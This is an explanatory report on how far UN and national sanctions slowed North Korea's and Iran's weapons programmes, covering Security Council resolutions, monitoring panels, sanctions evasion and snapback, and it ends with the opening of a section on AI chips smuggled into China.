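Two cases cannot show how much inspection or interception adds, because Iraq and Libya differed in too many other ways. Iraq had lost a war, and allied aircraft had bombed its nuclear plants. It also had scientists who had already run a large programme, whereas Libya depended on foreign suppliers. The Council made disarmament a condition for lifting the embargo on Iraq, while for Libya a condition was the surrender of bombing suspects. Any of these differences could account for part of the contrast. Libya also gave up its programme before it had a bomb, so a researcher who counted only finished weapons would see the same result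 in both countries.

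## Did UN sanctions slow North Korea's weapons programmes?

The embargo on North Korea specifically bans nuclear and missile technology, unlike the one on Libya. The UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2024), which oversees the sanctions, called them the most comprehensive the UN has in force. But the Council never sent inspectors with the powers they had in Iraq, and North Korea expelled the IAEA's staff in 2009. Under the sanctions, North Korea has gone from one small nuclear test to an estimated 60 warheads. The sanctions cut its recorded trade by more than half and probably made some missile parts harder to get, but nobody has managed to measure how much they delayed the weapons programmes. Since 2023 Russia has traded arms with North Korea, in breach of resolutions it voted for.

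### Ten resolutions and six nuclear tests

The Council was slow to impose sanctions on North Korea. Mutalov (2025), in *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*, recounts that IAEA inspectors found gaps in the country's nuclear declaration in 1992, and that the Council responded the next year with a resolution that only "called upon" it to honour its obligations. In 1994 the United States offered North Korea new reactors in return for a freeze on its nuclear work. Under this deal, the Agreed Framework, IAEA inspectors monitored the plutonium plant at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, until the early 2000s. Most observers credit the deal with blocking the plutonium route to a bomb, although North Korea began a secret uranium enrichment programme in the late 1990s. The best-documented pause in its nuclear programme therefore came from a deal with the United States,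 monitored by inspectors, before the UN had imposed any sanctions.

MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) counts ten sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017. (MSMT, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, is a group of eleven states that now tracks breaches.)

| What North Korea did | Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
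| October 2006: first nuclear test | 1718 (October 2006) | Bans on heavy arms, listed nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods |
| May 2009: second nuclear test | 1874 (June 2009) | Ban on all arms exports and most arms imports; panel of experts |
| December 2012: satellite launch | 2087 (January 2013) | More names on the sanctions list |
| February 2013: third nuclear test | 2094 (March 2013) | Compulsory financial restrictions; inspection on credible information |
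| January 2016: fourth nuclear test; February: satellite launch | 2270 (March 2016) | Ban on all arms; inspection of all cargo |
| September 2016: fifth nuclear test | 2321 (November 2016) | Cap on coal exports; ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| Spring 2017: missile launches | 2356 (June 2017) | More names on the list |
| July 2017: first intercontinental missile tests | 2371 (August 2017) | Ban on exports of coal, iron and iron ore; no increase in workers abroad |
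| September 2017: sixth nuclear test | 2375 (September 2017) | Ban on textile exports; no new work permits; first cap on refined oil |
| November 2017: third intercontinental missile test | 2397 (December 2017) | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to return by December 2019; ban on industrial machinery |

Until 2016 the Council mostly banned weapons, the goods for making them and their financing. Over the next two years it banned most of North Korea's exports. Coal had earned $1.2 billion in 2016, about 40 per cent of export revenue, according to Mutalov. He adds that in 2017 the Trump administration also wanted sanctions it could offer to lift in negotiations. Export bans are easier to apply than controls on machine parts because customs officers can easily recognise bulk goods such as coal. In the Council's other cases, too, commodity bans have constrained targets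 more often than arms embargoes have.

Each resolution followed a test or a launch, so we can't tell from the dates what the sanctions prevented. But despite bans on weapons technology, North Korea got a powerful bomb and an intercontinental missile within eleven years. MSMT counts more than 120 ballistic missiles fired from 2006 to 2017, or roughly 10 a year, and about 150 from 2019 to April 2025, or roughly 24 a year. Some of the later launches were probably military drills rather than development tests, so the faster pace is only rough evidence of technical progress.

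North Korea paused its nuclear tests and intercontinental missile launches after the widest bans. It declared a moratorium on the launches in 2018 and kept to it until 2022, and it did not carry out a seventh nuclear test for at least seven years after the sixth. The export bans were evidently harming its economy, because at the Hanoi summit in February 2019 its foreign minister said it had asked for relief from five of the resolutions of 2016 and 2017 in exchange for dismantling facilities at Yongbyon. But its leader, Kim Jong Un, had declared the nuclear force complete in November 2017, before those bans could have had their full effect, and he may have felt that the programme could withstand a pause.

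### Lost exports and stolen cryptocurrency

KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimates that North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, and its total trade from $6.5 billion to $2.8 billion. North Korea didn't close its borders until January 2020, so the pandemic can't explain this fall, but it does make the following years hard to interpret. Total trade fell to under $900 million in 2020, probably mostly because of the closure, and was back near its 2018 level by 2023. All these figures exclude smuggling.

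The government found other income, including from cybertheft. *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), a review of the panel's last report on the North Korea website 38 North, cites an estimate that 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies brought in $3 billion over six years, and says that 17 thefts in 2023 may have brought in $750 million. Some governments told the panel that cybertheft supplied half of North Korea's foreign income and 40 per cent of the money for its banned weapons. Those shares are guesses because the budget is secret, but the thefts are easier to trace and have grown.

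MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) attributes at least $1.19 billion in thefts to North Korea for 2024 and at least $1.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The nine-month figure includes $1.4 billion from one exchange, Bybit. The US State Department put the total for all of 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

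North Korea also earns money from workers abroad, although UN sanctions required every state to send them home by December 2019. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that they contributed $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

| | 2017 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in China | Nearly 50,000 | 20,000 to 70,000 |
| Workers in Russia | About 30,000 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
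| Annual income for the government | About $500 million | $450 million to $800 million |

The 2017 figures come from Mutalov and the latest from MSMT. The ranges are wide, but they give little sign that the repatriation order reduced the income. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

Thefts and wages together came to about $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion in 2025, close to what North Korea earned from all its exports in 2016. The comparison somewhat overstates the recovery, because launderers take a share of stolen cryptocurrency, one theft made up most of the 2025 total, and North Korea already had workers abroad in 2016. But theft costs less to run than mining, so more of the money is profit. A trade ban has no direct effect on theft, which involves no exports. The Council's financial rules matter only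 when North Korea tries to turn the cryptocurrency into money that suppliers will accept. MSMT reports that North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder proceeds from thefts and from IT work done abroad.

In its last report, the panel of experts found that North Korea had probably imported two or three times its annual limit of refined oil by the end of September 2023, the sixth year in a row it had exceeded the cap. North Korean tankers made 87 deliveries in those nine months. In many earlier cases, the panel had found tankers taking on oil from other ships at sea, which helps to hide the supplier. Fifty-five states called for action on the breaches, but Russia and China blocked it.

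The cap on North Korea's refined oil imports has failed as a limit, but the country may still get much less oil than it would in an open market. American officials estimated in 2017 that it had been importing about 4.5 million barrels of refined products a year. Even three times the cap, 1.5 million barrels in nine months, would be less than half that rate. 38 North concludes from the oil and cybertheft figures that the sanctions have "reached a failure point", which goes too far for oil.

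### Did the sanctions delay the weapons or teach North Korea to make them?

North Korea can replace lost income more easily than it can replace a part that only a few foreign firms make. According to 38 North, the panel's last report described North Korea as making more and more of its key materials and technology at home but still facing technical bottlenecks in its missile programme.

In 2024, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the remains of five North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine. MSMT reports that the organisation found recently made foreign components, which had reached North Korea through distributors in other countries. One missile contained parts stamped "113", probably for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. Investigators documented it that August, so it had gone from factory to battlefield within about eight months.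 The embargo was therefore still failing to keep foreign parts from the production line more than six years after the strictest resolutions. But the parts also show that North Korea hasn't replaced all foreign components, because it would have little reason to smuggle in parts it could make equally well at home.

Sanctions can both delay North Korea's access to a part and encourage it to make the part itself. Suppose a missile plant could buy a sensor abroad in a month. An embargo stops the purchase, and North Korean engineers need four years to make a substitute. In the third year, the embargo would look like a success. From the fifth year on, it would no longer limit the plant's supply of sensors, and other countries could no longer put pressure on the plant by withholding them. North Korea could then sell the finished missiles. According to one MSMT member, it transferred at least 100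 ballistic missiles to Russia in 2024.

Whether sanctions caused the domestic production is less clear. Self-reliance was North Korea's official ideology long before 2006, and a government preparing for war has reason to distrust foreign suppliers anyway. Researchers could separate these explanations if they knew when North Korea switched from importing each part to making it. If it started making banned parts soon after each ban but kept importing comparable parts that were still legal, the sanctions probably caused the switch. If it replaced both at the same pace, its own policy would explain more.

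Measuring the length of the delay requires a different comparison, with countries that developed similar weapons while they could buy parts freely. North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile, which used liquid fuel, in 2017, and its first solid-fuel one in 2023. Shortages of embargoed materials could explain some of those six years, but so could the moratorium on launches or the ordinary difficulty of casting very large solid-fuel motors. Investigators in Iraq could question the scientists and read captured files, but outsiders have had no such access in North Korea.

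Warhead totals are poor evidence of whether sanctions slowed North Korea's weapons programmes. Dong-Ilbo's *SIPRI “北 핵탄두 60기 보유 추정…3년새 2배로* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report, compares SIPRI's estimates of 30 warheads in 2023 and 60 in January 2026. SIPRI stresses that its figures are highly uncertain, as VOA's *SIPRI,북한 보유 핵탄두 추정치 50기에서 60기로 상향 조정* notes, but thinks North Korea may have enough nuclear material for 90. That material comes from North Korea's own reactors and enrichment plants, so foreign customs checks can do little to limit it now. The rising total shows that sanctions haven't ended the programme, but not whether an embargo can still slow work on missile guidance systems.

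Russian help since 2023 is an unplanned test of that question. If North Korea suddenly improves in areas where it was stuck, isolation was probably part of the reason. According to one MSMT member, Russia shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, and their guidance then improved. This is only weak evidence that sanctions caused delay, because even without an embargo North Korea would have had no combat data on these missiles before the war.

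### Russia breaks an embargo it voted for

Russia and China voted for all ten resolutions. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), North Korea began sending Russia ammunition in September 2023 for the war in Ukraine, and by April 2025 it had shipped more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods. It also sent rocket launchers and heavy guns, as well as more than 11,000 troops in late 2024 and an estimated 3,000 or more in early 2025.

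Russia supplied at least one modern mobile air defence vehicle, jamming equipment and the knowledge to operate them. It trained the troops and let two UN-sanctioned North Korean banks make payments through rouble accounts. It also supplied oil without the concealment of earlier years. The BBC and the Open Source Centre, a British research group, found that North Korean tankers called at a terminal in Russia's Far East 43 times between March and October 2024 and took on more than a million barrels. The two governments that reported deliveries to the sanctions committee that year declared a total of only about 60 per cent of the 500,000-barrel annual limit.

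The arms embargo bars North Korea from importing or exporting arms and covers military training. Russia at first denied receiving North Korean weapons. In June 2024 the two countries signed a treaty in which each promised military aid "with all means at its disposal" if the other was attacked (quoted in Mutalov). The clause cites Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence. In April 2025 both governments confirmed that North Korean troops had fought for Russia, and North Korea cited the treaty as its justification. President Putin has argued that the Council's sanctions are an American-inspired policy and should be revised.

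The treaty can't excuse the arms shipments, because Charter obligations override it. The shipments also began nine months before the treaty, and eleven months before Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. Self-defence is a more serious argument, since the Charter recognises it, but it depends on treating Russia as the victim of an armed attack in a war that Russia started by invading Ukraine. Putin's complaint about the sanctions is an argument for changing them, which would take a new vote. The shipments have had no consequences in the Council, where Russia can veto any measure against itself.

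### The end of the panel

In Resolution 2397, the Security Council said it "will take action" to restrict North Korea's oil supply further if the country launched another missile of intercontinental range. North Korea resumed such launches in 2022. The United States then proposed a lower cap on oil, but Russia and China vetoed it, their first vetoes on North Korea. Further restrictions still required a Council vote, even though the resolution's wording resembled an automatic penalty.

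On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts. The sanctions remained in force, but after the panel closed in April no independent UN body investigated breaches. 38 North reports that Russia and China had made renewing the panel conditional on the sanctions expiring after a year. Russia called the panel an "obedient tool" of North Korea's opponents.

MSMT argues that Russia's real aim was to avoid scrutiny, and the timing supports this. Three weeks before the veto, the panel had published evidence that the Russian ship *Angara* brought 300 containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to a Russian naval facility in September 2023. But Russia's demand for an expiry date was also partly sincere. Mutalov notes that Russia and China had pushed between 2017 and 2021 for relief on minor goods such as seafood, without trying to end the sanctions altogether. Without an end date,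 a single veto can keep the sanctions in place for good.

38 North sees the great powers' loss of a shared interest in preventing proliferation as the larger change. Even during the Cold War, it notes, the Soviet Union gave the United States intelligence that helped to stop a South African nuclear test. The North Korean record supports Coe's view that restraint depends on agreement between the great powers. The resolutions grew stricter while the permanent members agreed. After they stopped agreeing, the same legal duties still bound Russia but had much less effect on its behaviour.

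### Monitoring from outside the UN

Eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the panel's work. They are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. By September 2026 the team had published three reports, on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, its cyber theft and its workers abroad. The team combines intelligence from its members with public information. Before publishing the third report, it told 35 countries what it had found about them and invited replies.

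Because the team operates outside the UN, no single government can veto its existence, but it also has no UN mandate. Neither the team nor the old panel could force a government to answer, but the panel's letters carried the Council's authority. MSMT (2025) reached the Council's president as an attachment to a letter, and the UN circulated it as an official document, but the Council has no duty to act on it. Russia or China can still block an MSMT member's proposal that the sanctions committee list a company. Mutalov expects such coalitions to struggle for legitimacy because a small group of like-minded states writes the rules and relies on its own intelligence.

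That reliance also affects how far readers can trust the numbers. One MSMT member estimated that Russian ships brought as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, using public information, put the total at 4.2 million to 5.8 million over a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025. Either figure would be a massive breach of the embargo. But MSMT's members are mostly US allies, and it includes nobody from Russia, China or the non-aligned countries who could challenge a high estimate before publication.

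In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, issued after the third report, the eleven governments called on the Council to restore the panel. North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report and described its own dealings with other countries as normal economic cooperation, according to Khaleej Times' *North Korea rejects sanctions pressure, vows to defend ties with other countries* (2026).

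Since then, the new penalties have come from national governments and the European Union. In October 2026 the EU listed North Korean and Russian targets that it accuses of helping the weapons programmes (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*). They were part of a package covering 1,569 people and organisations, most of them in Russia's arms industry. Later that month eleven countries and the EU welcomed this and similar steps by the United States and Australia in a joint statement. North Korea replied on 31 October that sanctions would not change its position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*). These measures can close European, American and Australian banks and markets to the firms involved. But nearly all of North Korea's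 overseas workers are in China and Russia, where the sanctioning governments have little power to enforce the measures.

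## Did UN sanctions slow Iran's nuclear programme, and what remains of them?

Iran was under UN sanctions when it agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with six governments and the European Union. Over the previous nine years it had increased its centrifuges from a few hundred to about 19,000. The UN bans on nuclear goods probably delayed its more advanced centrifuges, but American and European sanctions on oil and banking probably did more to bring about the deal. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in January 2016. According to the UN Secretariat, they returned in September 2025, but Russia and China deny this, and war has since made their effect almost impossible to measure.

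### More centrifuges after each resolution

Power reactors usually need uranium that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Bombs need about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. In July 2006 the UN Security Council therefore passed Resolution 1696, which required Iran to suspend enrichment but imposed no sanctions. Iran kept enriching, and the Council then imposed four rounds of sanctions. The last column of the table gives rounded counts from the IAEA's reports of the time.

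| Date | Main additions | Centrifuges installed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006: Resolution 1737 | Ban on listed nuclear and missile goods; asset freeze; sanctions committee | About 330, in a pilot plant |
| March 2007: Resolution 1747 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; request to withhold new loans from the government | About 650 in the main plant at Natanz, some unfinished |
| March 2008: Resolution 1803 | Ban on nearly all listed dual-use items; first travel bans; request to inspect cargo of two Iranian carriers | About 3,000 |
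| June 2010: Resolution 1929 | Ban on selling Iran heavy arms; ban on work on nuclear-capable missiles; wider inspection and financial clauses; panel of experts | About 8,500 |
| November 2013: interim deal | No new UN sanctions; Iran stops expanding | About 19,000, roughly half of them enriching |
| January 2016: final deal takes effect | The Council lifts its sanctions | About 6,100 |

The first resolution's dual-use clause left each exporting state to judge which sales to block. Resolution 1803 removed much of that discretion. From March 2008, states had to withhold nearly everything on the dual-use list, regardless of their own view of the buyer.

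Russia and China voted for all four resolutions. The first was unanimous (UN, 2006). The fourth passed by 12 votes to 2, with Lebanon abstaining (UN, 2010). Brazil and Turkey voted against it because they thought a declaration just agreed in Tehran gave diplomacy a better chance.

The counts show no slowdown. Iran added about 5,500 machines in the 27 months between the third and fourth resolutions, or roughly 200 a month. In the 41 months after the fourth and strictest resolution, passed in 2010, it added about 10,500, or roughly 250 a month. That resolution did not stop the expansion, but Iran might have added even more machines in an open market, and it may have used parts it had bought before 2006.

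### The wait for better machines

Nearly all of these centrifuges were IR-1s, a crude first-generation type based on designs from the Khan network, and Iran had learned to make most of the parts itself. The newer IR-2m can enrich uranium several times as fast, but it needs carbon fibre for its rotor and maraging steel, an exceptionally strong steel that few companies produce. Exporters' control lists cover suitable grades of both materials, so the UN bans did too.

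Iran began testing a machine of this newer family in early 2008. It did not start installing IR-2ms in the main plant until early 2013, and had installed about 1,000 by that summer. None had begun enriching uranium when the interim deal stopped the work.

By 2013, a shortage of materials could have caused at most those five years of delay, and probably less, because testing and redesign would have taken some of that time anyway. The UN panel of experts on Iran judged in 2011 and 2012 that sanctions were slowing the purchase of critical items. The panel's evidence came largely from seizures and customs cases, so it is better evidence that purchases failed than that a lack of steel held up a workshop that was otherwise ready.

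Centrifuge counts could understate the effect of even a short delay. If one IR-2m has the capacity of four IR-1s, then the 1,000 IR-2ms that Iran installed in 2013 had the capacity of 4,000 IR-1s. A shortage that delayed advanced machines would have deprived Iran of considerable capacity even as its total number of centrifuges kept rising.

The shortage did not last. Iran announced its own carbon-fibre plant in 2011, and in the early 2020s it installed thousands of advanced centrifuges under heavy American sanctions. By then it could evidently make or smuggle what it needed. The ban on materials may well have slowed the programme somewhat before the deal, but it didn't give other countries a permanent way to restrain it.

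### Oil, banks and sabotage

None of the four resolutions banned the purchase of Iranian oil. The pressure on oil came from the United States and the EU. In December 2011 Congress passed a law that threatened penalties for foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments, cut off the main Iranian banks in March 2012, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil that July. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over 1 million in 2013.

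The American law imposes secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign firms that deal with the target. Suppose a bank in Seoul earns $20 million a year from payments for Iranian oil, and $500 million from business that passes through New York. Neither Korean law nor any UN resolution forbids the oil payments. But if the bank sees a 10 per cent chance that Washington will close its New York accounts, its expected loss is $50 million a year, and it will probably stop handling the payments even if the Korean government doesn't agree to the sanctions.

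Sabotage also interfered with the programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, roughly an eighth of the machines there. Iran soon replaced them. Unidentified attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Security Council Resolution 1929 therefore did not cause every setback of those years.

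Diplomacy also changed. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on getting sanctions lifted. The United States accepted that Iran would keep some uranium enrichment, although the Council had demanded since 2006 that it suspend all of it. The final deal let Iran enrich with about 5,000 centrifuges. The coercion therefore achieved only part of the Council's original demand, and Iran's concession depended on one from the United States.

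### Legal cover

Some people argue that the UN resolutions mattered chiefly because they gave legal and political cover for these harsher national measures. Resolution 1929 offers some support for this view. Its preamble notes a potential link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work, although its binding paragraphs do not restrict the oil trade. The following month the EU cited the resolution when it restricted investment in Iranian oil and gas. European governments could tell their parliaments that they were building on a Security Council decision, and the United States could say the same to Japan or South Korea.

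Events in 2018 count against the stronger form of this argument. The United States left the deal that May and restored its secondary sanctions, although the UN had lifted its own. The EU made it illegal for European companies to comply with the main American measures. Many large European companies left Iran anyway, and its oil exports fell by well over half within about a year. Large firms with business in the United States evidently feared American penalties even without a UN resolution behind them.

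The EU imposed its own oil embargo on Iran in 2012, but in 2018 it tried to protect trade with Iran. The UN resolutions probably contributed to that difference, even if the American withdrawal from a working nuclear agreement explains more of it. The cover that the resolutions gave for sanctions seems to have mattered more to governments than to companies. The resolutions also obliged states with no Iran sanctions of their own to block shipments of centrifuge parts to Iran.

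### A legal way to buy nuclear goods

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, replaced the ban on nuclear goods with a procurement channel. A state whose company wanted to sell Iran a listed item sent a proposal to the Council. A working group of the deal's participants, coordinated by the EU, examined the item, the quantity and the end user, normally within twenty working days. If the group recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council passed a resolution against it within five working days. Iran had to let the IAEA see where it used specifically nuclear goods, and let exporting states check how it used dual-use ones.

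The channel made the rule simpler for customs officers. Any listed pump bound for Iran without an approval was illegal, so an officer didn't have to guess how the buyer would use it. The channel also gave Iranian factories less reason to use smugglers for ordinary industrial goods.

Exporters rarely used the procurement channel, which handled only about fifty proposals in its first five years, most of which passed. This could mean that Iran needed few listed goods, that it still bought them illegally, or that foreign companies stayed away. The last explanation is especially plausible after the United States left the deal in May 2018, because UN approval didn't protect sellers from US penalties. The channel's record therefore can't be used to judge how well it would have worked if the United States had stayed.

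### How snapback works

If the Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators in 2015 had to solve this problem, so under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring the sanctions back automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

If a participant in the deal tells the Council that Iran has significantly failed to carry out its commitments, the Council has thirty days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return. Any permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and no other member can prevent it.

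France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. South Korea, as the Council's president, then introduced the required draft resolution to continue sanctions relief, according to Security Council Report (2025). The UN reported that the draft failed on 19 September, and that a Russian and Chinese text to extend the deal received four votes a week later, with nine against and two abstentions. That text needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without a veto. The Secretariat considered the sanctions to have returned on 27 September, and put the sanctions committee's website and sanctions list back online.

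Russia and China say that none of this had legal effect. According to the UN summary of a debate in March 2026, the Russian representative argued that the three European states and the United States had "stripped themselves of the right" to use snapback by violating the deal. Both governments conclude that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. This conclusion holds only if snapback had no legal effect, because otherwise it had already restored the sanctions and the expiry date would not have ended them.

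The American withdrawal in 2018 only weakly supports the Russian argument, because the United States did not trigger snapback in 2025. It had tried to in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant. The three European states never left the deal, though in October 2023 they kept some missile-related sanctions that the deal had scheduled for removal, arguing that Iran was already in breach. At the March debate, France's delegate said his country had never violated its obligations.

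The resolution's wording favours the Europeans. It allows a participant to give notification if it *believes* there has been significant non-performance, and it doesn't make this right conditional on the participant's own record. Russia and China have to rely on the more general principle that a state can't claim rights under an agreement it has broken. No court has ruled on the dispute, and a government that wants to keep trading with Iran can cite two permanent members in support of its reading of the law.

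### A committee that has not met

Snapback restored the bans without a vote, but the bodies that oversee them still need the agreement of Russia and China. Before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report noted that some analysts had warned of this.

| What the Council can do | Who can block it | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old bans in force | Nobody, if snapback was valid | The Secretariat treats them as binding; Russia and China do not |
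| Exempt payments from the asset freeze | Any committee member | 13 requests had gone through by June |
| Change the sanctions list | Any committee member | An American proposal failed |
| Appoint the panel of experts | Any committee member | Eight candidates failed |
| Renew the panel's mandate | Any permanent member | Russia and China vetoed it |
| Hear the committee's 90-day report | Any committee member | Russia and China blocked every report |
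| Debate the subject | No veto; nine votes are enough | The Council met in March, June, September and October |

Most of the committee's record comes from Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), which describes a draft report covering the nine months to June. The exemptions passed because nobody formally objected. In each case, Russia and China only sent a message saying they did not recognise the committee. Exemptions loosen the sanctions, so the two governments gave up little by letting them through. They were less passive about the sanctions list and the experts.

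The dispute also delayed the allocation of chairs for the Council's other committees for 2026, because members could not agree on who would chair the Iran committee. Pakistan proposed dealing with the Iran committee separately. In June, according to the UN, Liberia suggested that the Secretariat report on the sanctions until the committee could work. Arab News reported that the committee had still not met by September, a year after its return.

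On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the Council had been without a panel on Iran for the past year because appointing the experts required consensus, which it had not reached. The vetoes therefore ended a revived panel that had no appointed experts, unlike the 2024 veto, which closed a working panel on North Korea. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee has no fixed term, so Russia and China can't end it by vetoing a renewal.

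The United States accused Russia and China of trying to stifle reports about their own dealings with Iran. Russia replied that the draft had no legal basis. Both explanations could be true, since a state might vote against the panel because it denies the sanctions exist or because it is breaking them. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the American delegation said it would now focus on getting a committee chair and updating the list. Both still require Russian and Chinese consent. Britain pointed out that the sanctions themselves remained binding on every member despite the veto.

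The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in the same month for breaching its inspection obligations, the board's first such referral in twenty years. Arab News gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions; China, Niger and Russia voted against. A referral in 2006 led to Resolution 1737 within the year, but this time Russia and China would probably veto any new sanctions. They could not prevent a debate on 27 October, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes such as those on the agenda. The vote was again 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

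### Who watches Iran's trade now?

After the veto, the obvious model for monitoring the sanctions on Iran was the team that eleven governments had set up for North Korea. An Associated Press report carried by NDTV named France, Germany, Britain and the United States as possible members of a similar team for Iran. On 1 October the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said his government was "advancing an independent, multilateral panel" (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). No government had announced such a team by early December. The nearest substitute was a promise by the United States and its partners to share more intelligence on weapons technology going to or from Iran (The Jerusalem Post, *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*).

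There is little public evidence on whether the restored sanctions have changed what Iran can buy. Waltz alleged that Russia transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. An American government editorial published by VOA also alleges a transfer of attack helicopters in January 2026. If these claims are accurate, Russia ignored the restored arms embargo within months. But they come from the American government, which was fighting Iran soon afterwards, and there was no panel to examine the serial numbers.

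Missile fuel is a more specific case to watch. Iran Watch (2025), a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, reported that Iran apparently had not replaced the large solid-fuel mixers that Israel destroyed in October 2024. Chinese firms sell suitable mixers. If the restored sanctions bind China, it must block their sale to Iran, but China says the sanctions lapsed. China's own export laws may still cover the mixers, and Beijing had not indicated whether it would allow the sale. A delivery from China would show that the legal dispute had practical consequences. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether Chinese officials had refused a licence or Iran had never placed an order.

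Figures on Iran's finances can't show a change either. *Sanctions Update* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the US Treasury identified about $14.7 billion in transactions potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking (hidden payments through exchange houses and front companies). The total covers January 2025 to August 2026, nearly half of which fell before the UN sanctions returned, and the bulletin doesn't break it down by month.

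### Sanctions in the middle of a war

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, three months before snapback took effect. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June. When the strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. France's ambassador told the Council that this was enough for about ten nuclear devices. Nobody outside Iran has verified the amount since, and in October 2026 inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power station.

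Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not bring a settlement, and by September American forces were striking again. The United States also blockaded Iranian ports. Steptoe describes another American operation to stop advanced weapons and dual-use technology from moving overland or across the Caspian Sea, though Iran's neighbours were reluctant to help.

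If Iran installed no new centrifuges in 2026, the UN ban would be only one possible explanation. The bombing could have destroyed the workshops, or the blockade could have stopped the parts. An exporter could have refused the sale because of the ban, or because it feared American penalties. Iran's leaders might also have decided that rebuilding would only invite another attack. Davar's *יו"ר סבא"א*, an Israeli news report, quotes the IAEA's director general as saying that the agency had seen no repair work at the damaged sites since June 2025. He did not address other sites where Israel and the United States suspect that Iran has moved its work, so it would be uncertain whether Iran had in fact installed none.

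The best remaining evidence would come from countries outside the war. If licensing offices in Malaysia and Turkey, for example, refused more Iranian orders for listed dual-use goods after 27 September 2025, while their refusals for other buyers stayed the same, the restored UN sanctions might be the reason. But the United States was tightening its secondary sanctions in the same months, and an exporter that turned down an order would have had little reason to record whether it feared the UN sanctions or the American ones.

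## How many restricted AI chips reach China despite the controls?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted chips into China, perhaps a third of the country's AI computing power. Many smuggled chips pass through Malaysia and Singapore, which the controls do not bind because they are American law rather than a Security Council order. China still held only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its companies have since asked to buy far more American chips than they have received.

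### Four years of changing rules

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI models. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above certain limits on calculating speed and on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had slower links. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* reports that the Department tightened the rules a year later to cover such designs. The Department also extended the rules to countries in the Middle East and to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

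The next version for China, the H20, was much slower at computation. The table shows legal purchases as estimated in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023.

| Period | Nvidia chips that China could buy legally | Estimated purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 chips (62,000 H100e) |
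| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 chips (155,000 H100e) |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million chips (224,000 H100e) |

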